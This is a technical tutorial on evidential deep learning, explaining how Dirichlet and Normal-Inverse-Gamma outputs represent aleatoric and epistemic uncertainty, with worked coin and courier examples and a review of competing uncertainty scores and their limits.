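# Evidential deep learning: what Dirichlet, Normal-Inverse-Gamma and Gamma outputs can say about a model's uncertainty

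## From one predicted probability to a distribution over probabilities

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for estimating the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, while an evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a distribution over those probabilities. Users interpret the width of this distribution as a measure of how well the training data support the prediction.

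A distribution over probabilities can show how much evidence supports an estimate, which a single probability leaves out. Suppose one coin lands heads 3 times in 4 tosses and another lands heads 300 times in 400. Both records suggest a 75% chance of heads. But a fair coin gives three or more heads in four tosses about 31% of the time, so the first coin may well be fair. The second record is much stronger evidence against a fair coin, because 300 heads is ten standard deviations above the 200 that a fair coin would give on average.

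The Beta distribution puts it back in. It is a distribution over the unknown probability of heads, p, with density proportional to p^(α₁−1) · (1−p)^(α₂−1). With α₁ = α₂ = 1 it is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible. Starting from there, each head adds one to α₁ and each tail adds one to α₂. The first coin ends at Beta(4, 2), which has a mean of 0.67 and puts 95% of its mass between 0.28 and 0.95. The second ends at Beta(301, 101), with a mean of 0.75 and 95% of its mass between 0.71 and 0.79. (The first mean is below 0.75 because the flat starting point acts like one head and one tail seen in advance. After 400 tosses those two barely matter.)

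Updating is this easy because the Beta family is conjugate to coin tosses, which means that Bayes' rule turns one Beta distribution into another just by adding up counts. The parameters therefore act as pseudo-counts, which include both real observations and imagined ones from the prior. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) derives the same rule for any number of classes, with the Dirichlet distribution in place of the Beta.

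Conjugacy reaches well beyond coins. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose density has the form h(y) · exp(θ·u(y) − A(θ)), where θ is the parameter, u(y) is the summary of the data that matters for θ, and A(θ) makes the total probability equal one. Categorical, Gaussian and Poisson distributions all fit. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, write the conjugate prior for every such family with just two quantities: χ, the average summary of the imagined observations, and n, their number. After N real observations the update is

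n_new = n + N

χ_new = (n·χ + Σ u(yᵢ)) / (n + N)

For the first coin, n = 2 and χ = 1/2 at the start. Four tosses with three heads give n = 6 and χ = (1 + 3)/6 = 0.67, as before. Here χ is the best guess and n is the amount of support for it. Evidential methods also represent these two quantities separately.

A first-order distribution is an ordinary probabilistic prediction, such as "75% heads" or a Gaussian with a stated mean and variance. A second-order distribution, such as Beta(4, 2), is a distribution over first-order distributions and shows how plausible each one is. Averaging over the second-order distribution gives a single distribution over outcomes, called the predictive distribution.

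That averaging loses information. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias is equally plausible. The predictive probability of heads is 1/2 for both.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Those two coins illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and it should shrink as relevant data accumulate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign a probability of 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only their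 uncertainty about the word.

The law of total variance turns the distinction into arithmetic. Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then

Var(Y) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p)

where the expectation and the variance on the right run over the second-order distribution of p. The first term is the average randomness of the plausible coins, the aleatoric part. The second is the spread of the plausible coins themselves, the epistemic part.

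| What is known about the coin | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 3 heads in 4 tosses | 0.222 | 0.190 | 0.032 |
| 300 heads in 400 tosses | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.0005 |

For a Gaussian target with unknown mean μ and variance σ², the same law gives E[σ²] + Var(μ).

The aleatoric entry for the untested coin, 0.167, is an average over all the coins it might be. The actual coin's variance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, so the aleatoric figure is only a guess while epistemic uncertainty is large.

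Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that variance, one of several measures of epistemic uncertainty, is not highest under total ignorance. A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails has an epistemic variance of 0.25, three times that of a coin about which nothing is known. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives a second way to split uncertainty, based on entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The epistemic part, called mutual information, is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the plausible predictions. It is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 in natural units for the coin about which nothing is known, and zero for a coin known to be fair. Evidential papers use variance, mutual information and raw pseudo-counts, and the field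 has not settled on one of them.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only makes sense relative to a chosen set of inputs, outcomes and candidate models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner is given one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it is given two. With one feature, the overlap is aleatoric because more examples can't resolve it. Adding the second feature removes that uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the learner now has a harder function to fit and needs more data to fit it.

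### Where Bayesian neural networks and ensembles get their spread

For a coin, we can work out the second-order distribution by counting the outcomes of repeated flips. An image classifier almost never receives the same photograph twice, so there are no repeated outcomes to count for any one input. The older methods get around this by considering many networks at once.

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and uses the training data to update it to a posterior. Each setting of the weights gives a prediction at an input x, and the distribution of these predictions under the posterior is the second-order distribution at x. It is narrow where the data constrain the function tightly, because nearly all plausible settings give similar predictions there, and wider elsewhere.

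Depeweg and colleagues show why it is useful to separate epistemic uncertainty from the total. They generated 750 points from a curve whose noise varied along its length, with many points at the edges and in the centre and few in between. Epistemic uncertainty was high where points were scarce, but total uncertainty did not pick out those regions because noise dominated it. They then used each measure to choose which points to label next. After 150 rounds, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave a better test log-likelihood than choosing by total uncertainty on this problem (−1.79 against −1.92) and on a simulated control task (1.18 against 0.57). The results were about the same on a third problem, where the two measures behaved alike.

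Nobody has enough computing power to find the exact posterior over the weights of a large network, so practitioners approximate it, for instance with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the prediction many times. Charpentier and colleagues cite one attempt at more exact inference that used 512 of Google's TPUv3 processors and tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The result also depends on the prior over weights, and a sensible prior over millions of weights is hard to choose.

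Ensembles are cruder and easier. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. This is the law of total variance again, with the five networks used in place of the posterior. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, but this made the predictions worse because each network then saw only about 63% of the distinct examples. The spread of a standard deep ensemble therefore reflects randomness in training more than randomness in which data were collected. It is a useful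 proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but it should not be treated as the ground truth.

### One network that outputs the spread

An evidential network replaces the population of networks with a single network, whose last layer outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution. This distribution usually comes from the conjugate family: a Dirichlet for classes, a Normal-Inverse-Gamma for real-valued targets, or a Gamma for counts. One pass through the network then gives both the prediction and its spread. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) note that Bayesian methods and ensembles induce a distribution over class probabilities implicitly, and they propose training an evidential network, which they call a Prior Network, to output one explicitly. The distribution should be narrow and centred on even odds for an image that is ambiguous between two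 familiar classes, and wide for an image unlike anything in training.

In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) found that their evidential network made predictions faster than an ensemble of five networks run in parallel. Across nine regression datasets, the evidential network took between 0.84 and 1.18 milliseconds, and the ensemble took between 3.32 and 3.80.

Ulmer and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour on the Iris data, which contains measurements of three species of flower. They compare an evidential network with an ensemble of 50 models and with 50 dropout predictions. At a point where two species overlap, the evidential network puts its probability mass between those two. At a point far from all the data, it gives a nearly flat distribution over the possible class probabilities, while the ensemble and dropout predictions still lean towards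 two of the species. The example helps explain the idea but is weak evidence for it, because it shows only three hand-picked points.

Malinin and Gales write the full prediction with three layers: randomness in the outcome, a second-order distribution at each input, and a posterior over the weights. They then replace the posterior with a single trained network, which sets the uncertainty about the weights to zero. Most of the later dispute goes back to this omission. Malinin and Gales call the uncertainty in the middle layer "distributional" and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights, although many later papers call the middle layer epistemic too. *Bayesian Evidential Deep Learning with PAC Regularization* (2019) objects that an evidential network with fixed weights therefore has no epistemic term, and proposes restoring a distribution over the weights. Shen, Ryu and colleagues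 (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, similarly argue that the learned spread is spurious without randomness in the model.

The objection is not decisive as a point about definitions, because one can apply the law of total variance to the network's output distribution, as with the coin, and get a well-defined epistemic term. The important question is whether that term has the right value. A Beta(301, 101) for a coin comes from 400 tosses. A network produces the same two parameters from a function fitted by minimising a loss, and no step in the calculation has to count anything. Any claim that the parameters behave like counts therefore needs evidence that training made them do so.

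### Origins

The name comes from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018). The paper draws on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which can assign belief to a set of possibilities as a whole and so distinguishes ignorance from even odds. Its network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and zero evidence for every class represents ignorance. In the opening example, an image of the digit 1 is gradually rotated. An ordinary network comes to classify it as a 2 and then as a 5 with high probability, while the evidential network's uncertainty rises sharply after about 50 degrees.

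Malinin and Gales had arrived at a Dirichlet output a few months earlier using a Bayesian approach. Their training method was different: they included unfamiliar inputs and rewarded the network for producing a flat Dirichlet on them. Amini and colleagues extended the approach to real-valued targets in 2019 and described the parameters as "virtual observations". In 2021, *Natural Posterior Network* extended it to exponential-family distributions in general, including those for counts, and based the pseudo-count for each input on an estimate of the density of training data around it.

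### What a test can and cannot show

These papers support their claims mostly with two kinds of test, the first of which is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated in the first-order sense if about 75% of the events given a 75% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is calibrated but nearly useless. It also doesn't measure the spread of the distribution over probabilities. Beta(3, 1) and Beta(300, 100) both have mean 0.75, so they give the same forecasts and have the same first-order calibration, even though the second implies a hundred times as much evidence.

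The second is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The tester mixes inputs that resemble the training data with inputs from another source, such as photographs of objects among handwritten digits, and checks whether the uncertainty score is higher for the foreign inputs. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input scores above a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe OOD detection in *probly* as the task researchers most often use as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

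AUROC is a loose proxy for whether a score is accurate as a quantity, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it unchanged. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to an ordinary, non-evidential digit classifier. Its average confidence was 91%, which is absurd as a probability. Confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so confidence alone separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

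A stricter test is whether the spread is the right size. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a reference distribution for this, obtained by drawing many fresh training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and collecting the predictions at a given input. For a coin whose true chance of heads is 75%, repeating the experiment with 4 tosses gives estimates with a standard deviation of 0.22, and with 400 tosses 0.022. The Beta distributions for the two coins above have standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.022, so their spread is about the right size. This is harder to achieve with a network, because its training data contain single outcomes and never the probabilities behind them. Hüllermeier (2024), in *On the Challenge of Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*,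 asks whether minimising a loss on such data can produce a faithful second-order prediction at all. A further question is whether the spread of the output in existing evidential networks measures what the network does not know.

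## The Dirichlet family for class probabilities

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution from two classes to any number K. It is a distribution over lists of class probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_K), with density

Dir(p; α) = [Γ(S) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K))] · p₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ p_K^(α_K−1)

where every α_k is positive and S is their sum. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers between the integers, and the bracket only makes the total probability one.

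With three classes, each p is a point in a triangle. A corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Dir(1, 1, 1) is uniform over the triangle, Dir(20, 20, 20) is concentrated around the centre, and Dir(41, 1, 1) is concentrated near one corner. Parameters below one shift the probability mass towards the edges and corners. Under Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1), most of the mass is near the corners, so nearly all the plausible predictions are confident but favour different classes.

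Writing m_k for the mean probability of class k, the basic facts are

m_k = α_k / S

Var(p_k) = m_k(1 − m_k) / (S + 1)

Cov(p_j, p_k) = −m_j·m_k / (S + 1)

A Dirichlet's K parameters are equivalent to K − 1 free means (the last follows because the means sum to one) and the total S, which together determine every variance and covariance. For example, Dir(12, 6, 2) has means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.107, 0.100 and 0.065. Doubling all three parameters leaves the means unchanged and shrinks each standard deviation by 28%. If the means are fixed, no choice of parameters can shrink one standard deviation without shrinking the others.

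### Belief masses and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues based their use of the Dirichlet on subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang built on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. That theory divides one unit of belief among sets of classes, with belief in the full set representing ignorance. In *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion*, Jøsang considers the special case where only the individual classes and the full set receive belief. For ten classes, this reduces the number of non-empty sets that can receive belief from 1,023 to eleven. He shows that these belief assignments correspond one-to-one with Dirichlet distributions once the prior is fixed.

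In the version that Sensoy and colleagues use, the evidence for class k is e_k = α_k − 1, and

b_k = e_k / S

u = K / S

The belief masses b_k and the uncommitted mass u, usually called vacuity, sum to one. Their worked example has ten classes, with a belief mass of 0.8 for the first and zero for the others. Then u = 0.2, so S = 10/0.2 = 50, the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the Dirichlet is Dir(41, 1, …, 1). Its mean for the first class is 41/50 = 0.82, which is the belief mass of 0.8 plus a tenth of the uncommitted 0.2.

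The Dirichlet formulation leaves out much of Dempster–Shafer theory. Suppose a photograph clearly shows either a cat or a dog, and not a truck. The full theory can assign belief to the pair {cat, dog} without splitting it between the two. A Dirichlet has to split it, and the result looks the same as separate evidence for each animal. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) describes "hyper-opinions", which allow evidence for sets of classes but need an extension of the ordinary Dirichlet.

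The rule for combining evidence changes too. Jøsang imagines two sensors that have each recorded 198 good parts and no faulty ones from a production line. Under his convention, each has an uncommitted mass of 0.01. Pooling the counts halves this mass to 0.005, as doubling the data should, whereas Dempster's original rule multiplies the two masses and gives 0.0001. The Dirichlet version is therefore ordinary Bayesian counting described in different terms.

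Vacuity also depends on the choice of prior weight, which the Dirichlet alone does not determine. The general formulas are α_k = e_k + W·a_k and u = W/S, where a_k is the base rate of class k (its probability before any evidence) and W is the prior weight. Evidential networks mostly use W = K and a_k = 1/K, so that each class starts with a count of one, as *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Jøsang argues for W = 2 regardless of the number of classes. If there are 100 classes and all 100 observations belong to one of them, that class gets a probability of 101/200, or about a half, with W = 100, compared with 0.98 with W = 2.

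His other argument is that merging classes lowers the vacuity under W = K, even though it adds no information. Merging the last two classes of Dir(2, 2, 2) adds their parameters, giving Dir(2, 4). The vacuity then drops from 3/6 to 2/6 under W = K but stays at 2/6 under W = 2. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, mention both conventions and a variant that tunes W.

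The choice of W hardly matters when ranking inputs by one network's vacuity, since W/S gives the same order for any W, but it matters a good deal when interpreting a vacuity of 0.5 as a quantity.

### Four ways to score the spread

Vacuity is one of four common scores for the epistemic uncertainty in a Dirichlet. Another is mutual information, which Ulmer and colleagues write in closed form:

I = H(m) − [ψ(S + 1) − Σ m_k·ψ(α_k + 1)]

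Here H(m) is the entropy of the mean prediction, the term in square brackets is the mean entropy of the plausible predictions, and ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The formula is easy to evaluate when the parameters are whole numbers, because differences of ψ are then sums of reciprocals. For Dir(2, 2, 2), the bracketed term is ψ(7) − ψ(3) = 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.95. The mean prediction is uniform over three classes, so its entropy is ln 3 = 1.099 and the mutual information is 1.099 − 0.95 = 0.149.

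The summed variance adds up Var(p_k) over the classes and comes to (1 − Σ m_k²)/(S + 1). Differential entropy measures how spread out the density itself is:

h = ln B + (S − K)·ψ(S) − Σ (α_k − 1)·ψ(α_k)

where B is the reciprocal of the bracket in the density.

| Distribution | Vacuity (W = K) | Mutual information | (K − 1)/(2S) | Summed variance | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
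| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.265 | 0.333 | 0.167 | −0.69 |
| Dir(3, 1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.093 | −1.32 |
| Dir(2, 2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.167 | 0.095 | −0.94 |
| Dir(20, 20, 20) | 0.05 | 0.0165 | 0.0167 | 0.011 | −2.93 |

From Dir(2, 2, 2) to Dir(20, 20, 20), vacuity, mutual information and summed variance fall by factors of 10, 9 and 8.7. Differential entropy falls by 2.0, stated as a difference because a ratio would be meaningless for a score that is negative even for the flat distribution and has no lower limit.

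The scores can also rank distributions differently by uncertainty. Dir(3, 1, 1) has higher vacuity and mutual information than Dir(2, 2, 2), but lower differential entropy and slightly lower summed variance.

An approximation from Toure and Stephens (2026), *Not Just How Much, But Where*, explains the split. They show that when the plausible predictions lie close together, mutual information is roughly the sum over classes of Var(p_k)/(2m_k). Substituting the Dirichlet variance cancels the m_k in the denominator, so each class contributes (1 − m_k)/(2(S + 1)) and the total is (K − 1)/(2(S + 1)). Liu and colleagues derive the same leading behaviour, (K − 1)/(2S), for large S. In a Dirichlet, mutual information therefore depends almost entirely on S, while summed variance also depends on how uneven the mean is. For example, Sensoy and colleagues' Dir(41, 1, …, 1) and an even Dir(5, …, 5) over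 ten classes both have S = 50 and a vacuity of 0.2. Their mutual information is similar, at 0.076 and 0.087, but their summed variances, 0.006 and 0.018, differ by a factor of nearly three.

Jürgens and colleagues list ten evidential methods that handle classification. Six score uncertainty by pseudo-counts, three by mutual information and one by entropy. The software library by Hofman and colleagues uses vacuity.

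Researchers disagree about which score should be called "epistemic". Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information is not highest under ignorance, a flaw Hüllermeier and Waegeman had found in variance. The coin with either two heads or two tails scores 1 bit, while the coin of unknown bias scores only 0.28 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

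They also object that mutual information changes when the mean moves, even if the spread stays the same. With two classes, a standard deviation of 0.05 in the probability of one class gives a mutual information of about 0.005 nats when the mean is 0.5 and about 0.014 nats when it is 0.9.

Their experiments with ensembles and another approximate Bayesian method also raise a concern about the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. It fell in three of four cases as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images, although more data can't make the images themselves less ambiguous.

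Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the summed variance instead, which stays the same when the spread moves. Toure and Stephens reply that this property has a drawback. The variance of a probability with mean m can't exceed m(1 − m), so a class with a mean of 0.01 never scores above 0.0099, however much the models disagree about it. This is a problem when the rare class is a dangerous disease.

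They keep the division by 2m_k and report one score per class. On retinal photographs of diabetic patients, withholding predictions according to the scores of the classes that need treatment cut the risk on the remaining cases by 34.7% compared with using mutual information and 56.2% compared with using variance. They used a Bayesian network. An evidential network's per-class scores could not add information in the same way because, by the cancellation above, a Dirichlet's score for class k is (1 − m_k)/(2(S + 1)), which depends only on the means and S.

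The choice of uncertainty measure apparently matters little for telling familiar images from foreign ones. Sale and colleagues scored the same ensembles of five networks with mutual information, summed variance and a per-class form of entropy. The AUROC was between 0.882 and 0.895 with clothing images as the familiar set and handwritten digits as the foreign one, and between 0.745 and 0.761 with CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) as the familiar set and house numbers as the foreign one. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so the sizes of the scores may still differ widely.

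### Why one label per input leaves S open

Averaging over the Dirichlet gives label y a predictive probability of α_y/S, and multiplying every α_k by ten does not change it. Dir(2, 2, 2) and Dir(20, 20, 20) therefore both give each class a probability of 1/3, even though they differ roughly tenfold in most of the scores above.

A single label therefore gives no evidence for one of these distributions over the other, because its log-likelihood, ln α_y − ln S, is −1.099 under both. A million photographs with one label each do not help either, because the log-likelihood of the dataset is a sum of such terms. In statistical terms, S is not identifiable from the predictive distribution.

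Unlike single labels, several labels per photograph would distinguish Dir(2, 2, 2) from Dir(20, 20, 20), given enough photographs. If p is drawn from the Dirichlet once for each photograph and two labels are then drawn from that same p, the chance that both are class k is α_k(α_k + 1)/(S(S + 1)). The two labels therefore match 43% of the time under Dir(2, 2, 2) and 34% under Dir(20, 20, 20). But this difference would show how much the true probabilities vary among photographs that the network can't tell apart, not how much the network has learned.

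Ordinary training sets have one label per photograph, so the S that a trained network outputs must come from some other part of the set-up, such as a penalty term, a loss that depends on more than the mean, or the way the network links its outputs for different inputs.

### Two camps of models

Even if we knew the right second-order distribution, a Dirichlet might not be able to represent it. Suppose half the plausible models predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the other half predict (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The two halves give very different probabilities for classes 1 and 2 but exactly the same probability for class 3.

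The means are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05. Every model is 0.425 away from the mean on class 1, so the variance there is 0.425² = 0.181. Matching it requires

0.475 × 0.525 / (S + 1) = 0.181

which gives S of about 0.38. The same S then applies to class 3, where it implies a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1.38), or about 0.19. The true value is zero. Matching class 3 instead would need an infinite S, which wipes out the disagreement over the other two. Matching the summed variance is no real compromise: S rises to 0.51 and the standard deviation for class 3 is still 0.18.

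The rest of the fitted distribution is also wrong. Its parameters are about (0.18, 0.18, 0.02), so its density is concentrated at the corners of the triangle, and typical draws are much more confident than either group of real models. Its mean entropy is 0.24, compared with 0.39 for the real models. Total uncertainty is the same for both, so the epistemic part is too high, with a mutual information of 0.61 instead of 0.46. Vacuity is 3/0.38, or about 7.9, although it is meant to be a share and so shouldn't exceed 1.

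Three separate limits are at work in cases like this.

- **One concentration for all classes.** A network may have seen thousands of trucks and hardly any cats or dogs. It should then be sure how likely "truck" is and unsure how the rest divides. A Dirichlet has only S to set both.
- **Covariances fixed by the means.** The correlation between two class probabilities is −√(m_j·m_k / ((1 − m_j)(1 − m_k))), which does not involve S at all and is always negative. Let half the models predict (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) for cat, dog, car and truck, and half the reverse. "Cat" and "dog" now rise and fall together perfectly. The Dirichlet with the same means has a correlation of −1/3 between them.
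- **No two interior peaks.** At a peak inside the triangle, the ratio (α_k − 1)/p_k has to be the same for every class. Only one point can satisfy this, p_k = (α_k − 1)/(S − K), and it is a peak only if every α_k exceeds one. The two camps would need two.

Richer families remove some of these limits. For instance, *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) uses a mixture of Dirichlets that can have several peaks.

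We can't determine from the algebra how often the plausible models split into two camps at real inputs. If they mostly scatter in a single cloud around their mean, a Dirichlet may do well enough.

### What a floor of one rules out

Many evidential classifiers restrict the family further by adding one to a non-negative output, so that every α_k is at least 1. The network of Sensoy and colleagues and the implementation by Hofman and colleagues both do this. The lower bound is natural in the subjective-logic reading, where evidence can't be negative, and it also keeps vacuity between zero and one.

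It has a further advantage that is often overlooked in the dispute over measures. With the floor in place, the summed variance is highest for the flat Dirichlet, where S is smallest and the means are most even. The floor excludes the case that caused trouble for the variance, the coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed.

But the floor excludes every density that piles up at the corners or along the edges, even when such a density is right. Ulmer and colleagues describe one proposal that would mark unfamiliar inputs by putting the density along the edges of the triangle, and a network with the floor can't output such a density. It also can't closely match the two camps. A mean of 0.05 for class 3 needs S of at least 1/0.05 = 20, which caps the standard deviation for class 1 at 0.11, while the models' actual standard deviation is 0.425.

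More seriously, the floor ties evidence to confidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) illustrates the family with four three-class cases, in which the prediction is either dominated by one class or balanced, and either certain or uncertain. With a floor, "dominated but uncertain" is hardly there. The other K − 1 classes hold at least one count each, so the top class can have a mean of at most 1 − (K − 1)/S. Turned around, this says

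vacuity ≤ (1 − largest mean) · K / (K − 1)

With ten classes, a network that gives its favourite class 90% can't report a vacuity above 0.11, however little relevant data it has seen.

The effect on the spread grows with the number of classes. With a floor of one on each Dirichlet parameter, putting 90% on one class out of 1,000 requires S to be at least 9,990, so the standard deviation of that 90% is at most 0.003. The output layer therefore cannot express a belief that a learner might reasonably hold, such as "probably a heron, but I have seen very few herons".

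## The Normal-Inverse-Gamma family for real-valued targets

For a real-valued target, such as a distance or a travel time, the first-order prediction is usually a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The second-order distribution must therefore cover two unknown numbers at once. The conjugate family for this case is the Normal-Inverse-Gamma, which describes a target y in three steps:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

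μ given σ² ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

y given μ and σ² ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The Inverse-Gamma is a distribution over positive numbers with density β^α/Γ(α) · (σ²)^(−α−1) · exp(−β/σ²). An evidential regression network outputs the four parameters at each input. γ is the best guess at μ, and ν sets how tightly the plausible means cluster around it. β sets the scale of the noise variance, and α sets how tightly the plausible variances cluster. (This α is a single number, unrelated to the α_k of a Dirichlet.)

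μ and σ² are not independent here, because the second step makes the spread of μ proportional to the noise. Amini and colleagues motivate the family by assuming that the two factorise, but the density they arrive at does not.

### Counting observations of a number

Suppose N observations share the same μ and σ², with average ȳ and sum of squared deviations s. Bayes' rule then gives

ν_new = ν + N

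γ_new = (ν·γ + N·ȳ) / (ν + N)

α_new = α + N/2

β_new = β + s/2 + N·ν·(ȳ − γ)² / (2(ν + N))

Suppose we expect a courier's trips to last about 10 minutes, with γ = 10, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 2. Four trips take 11, 12, 13 and 16 minutes, so ȳ = 13 and s = 14. The update gives ν = 5, γ = 12.4, α = 4 and β = 2 + 7 + 3.6 = 12.6. The 3.6 comes from the gap between the expected 10 minutes and the observed mean of 13, which counts partly as evidence of noise.

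Each observation adds one to ν and one to 2α, so Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, interpret ν as the number of virtual observations behind the mean and 2α as the number behind the variance. They therefore correct the "total evidence" of Amini and colleagues from 2ν + α to ν + 2α. One observation adds 2 through ν and ½ through α under the original formula, but 1 through each under the corrected one. The choice of formula affects training because the penalty that Amini and colleagues add depends on the total evidence.

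Updating on N real observations also raises both ν and 2α by N. A network that outputs them separately can produce values equivalent to 50 observations about the mean and 3 about the variance, which no dataset could produce from a weak prior. Meinert and Lavin find such mismatches unnatural and propose fixing the ratio of the two counts. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, describes a variant that computes the parameters through the conjugate update instead of having the network output them directly. This follows the counting rules, but the count used in the update still needs its own justification.

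### Prediction, noise and ignorance

Amini and colleagues take three quantities from the four parameters:

prediction: E[μ] = γ

aleatoric: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic: Var(μ) = β / (ν(α − 1))

The second follows from integrating σ² against its density. The extra factor of σ² raises the exponent from −α − 1 to −α, which is the Inverse-Gamma form with α − 1 in place of α. The integral is therefore β^α/Γ(α) · Γ(α − 1)/β^(α−1), which simplifies to β/(α − 1). For the third, μ given σ² has variance σ²/ν and mean γ, which does not depend on σ². The law of total variance then gives Var(μ) = E[σ²]/ν.

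Before the four trips, the courier's aleatoric and epistemic variances were both 2. Afterwards they are 12.6/3 = 4.2 and 4.2/5 = 0.84. The noise estimate has roughly doubled because the trips varied more than expected, while the uncertainty about the average trip has fallen by more than half.

Lancaster University's lecture notes *Week 4 Multi-parameter models* show that the mean on its own follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. This distribution has 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of β/(να), and its tails are heavier when there are fewer degrees of freedom. For the courier, it gives a 95% probability that the average trip takes between 10.6 and 14.2 minutes.

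Some texts use the precision, 1/σ², in place of the variance. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, warns that books differ on this and that the variety confuses students. The family is the same but is called Normal-Gamma, and the precision has a Gamma distribution with mean α/β. Inverting that mean gives a variance of β/α, whereas the mean of the variance itself is β/(α − 1). With α = 3 and β = 2, these are 0.67 and 1, so two papers can report different aleatoric uncertainty from identical parameters.

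### The Student-t predictive distribution

Training data contain targets, not means and variances, so what matters for fitting is the distribution of y after averaging over both unknowns. We can do this in two steps. First average over μ. Given σ², the target is a Gaussian μ plus independent Gaussian noise, and variances add:

y given σ² ~ Normal(γ, σ²(1 + 1/ν))

Now average over σ². Write c = β(1 + ν)/ν. Multiplying the Gaussian density by the Inverse-Gamma density gives another function of the Inverse-Gamma form, with α + ½ in place of α and β + (y − γ)²·ν/(2(1 + ν)) in place of β. Its integral is therefore known, and the result is

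p(y) = Γ(α + ½) / (Γ(α)·√(2πc)) · [1 + (y − γ)²/(2c)]^(−α−½)

The predictive distribution is a Student-t distribution centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale c/α, where c = β(1 + ν)/ν. For α above 1, its variance is c/(α − 1), the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances.

The heavier tails are the main gain over a Gaussian. With α = 3 and c = 4, the variance is 2. The chance of a target more than three standard deviations from γ is 1.0%, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian of the same variance. Beyond five standard deviations it is about 0.09%, roughly 1,500 times the Gaussian figure. Heavier tails are sensible when the noise is estimated from few observations, because the true variance may be larger than the estimate. *Inferring a Gaussian distribution* (Minka, 1998) derives the predictive density for real samples and reports a simulated classification task in which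 using this density did better than plugging in a maximum-likelihood estimate.

Outliers also disturb the fit less than under a Gaussian loss, where a target's pull on γ grows in proportion to its error. Under the Student-t loss, the pull is (2α + 1)(y − γ)/(2c + (y − γ)²), which rises and then falls as the error grows. In the example, an error of 10 gives a pull of 0.65, compared with 5 under the Gaussian with variance 2.

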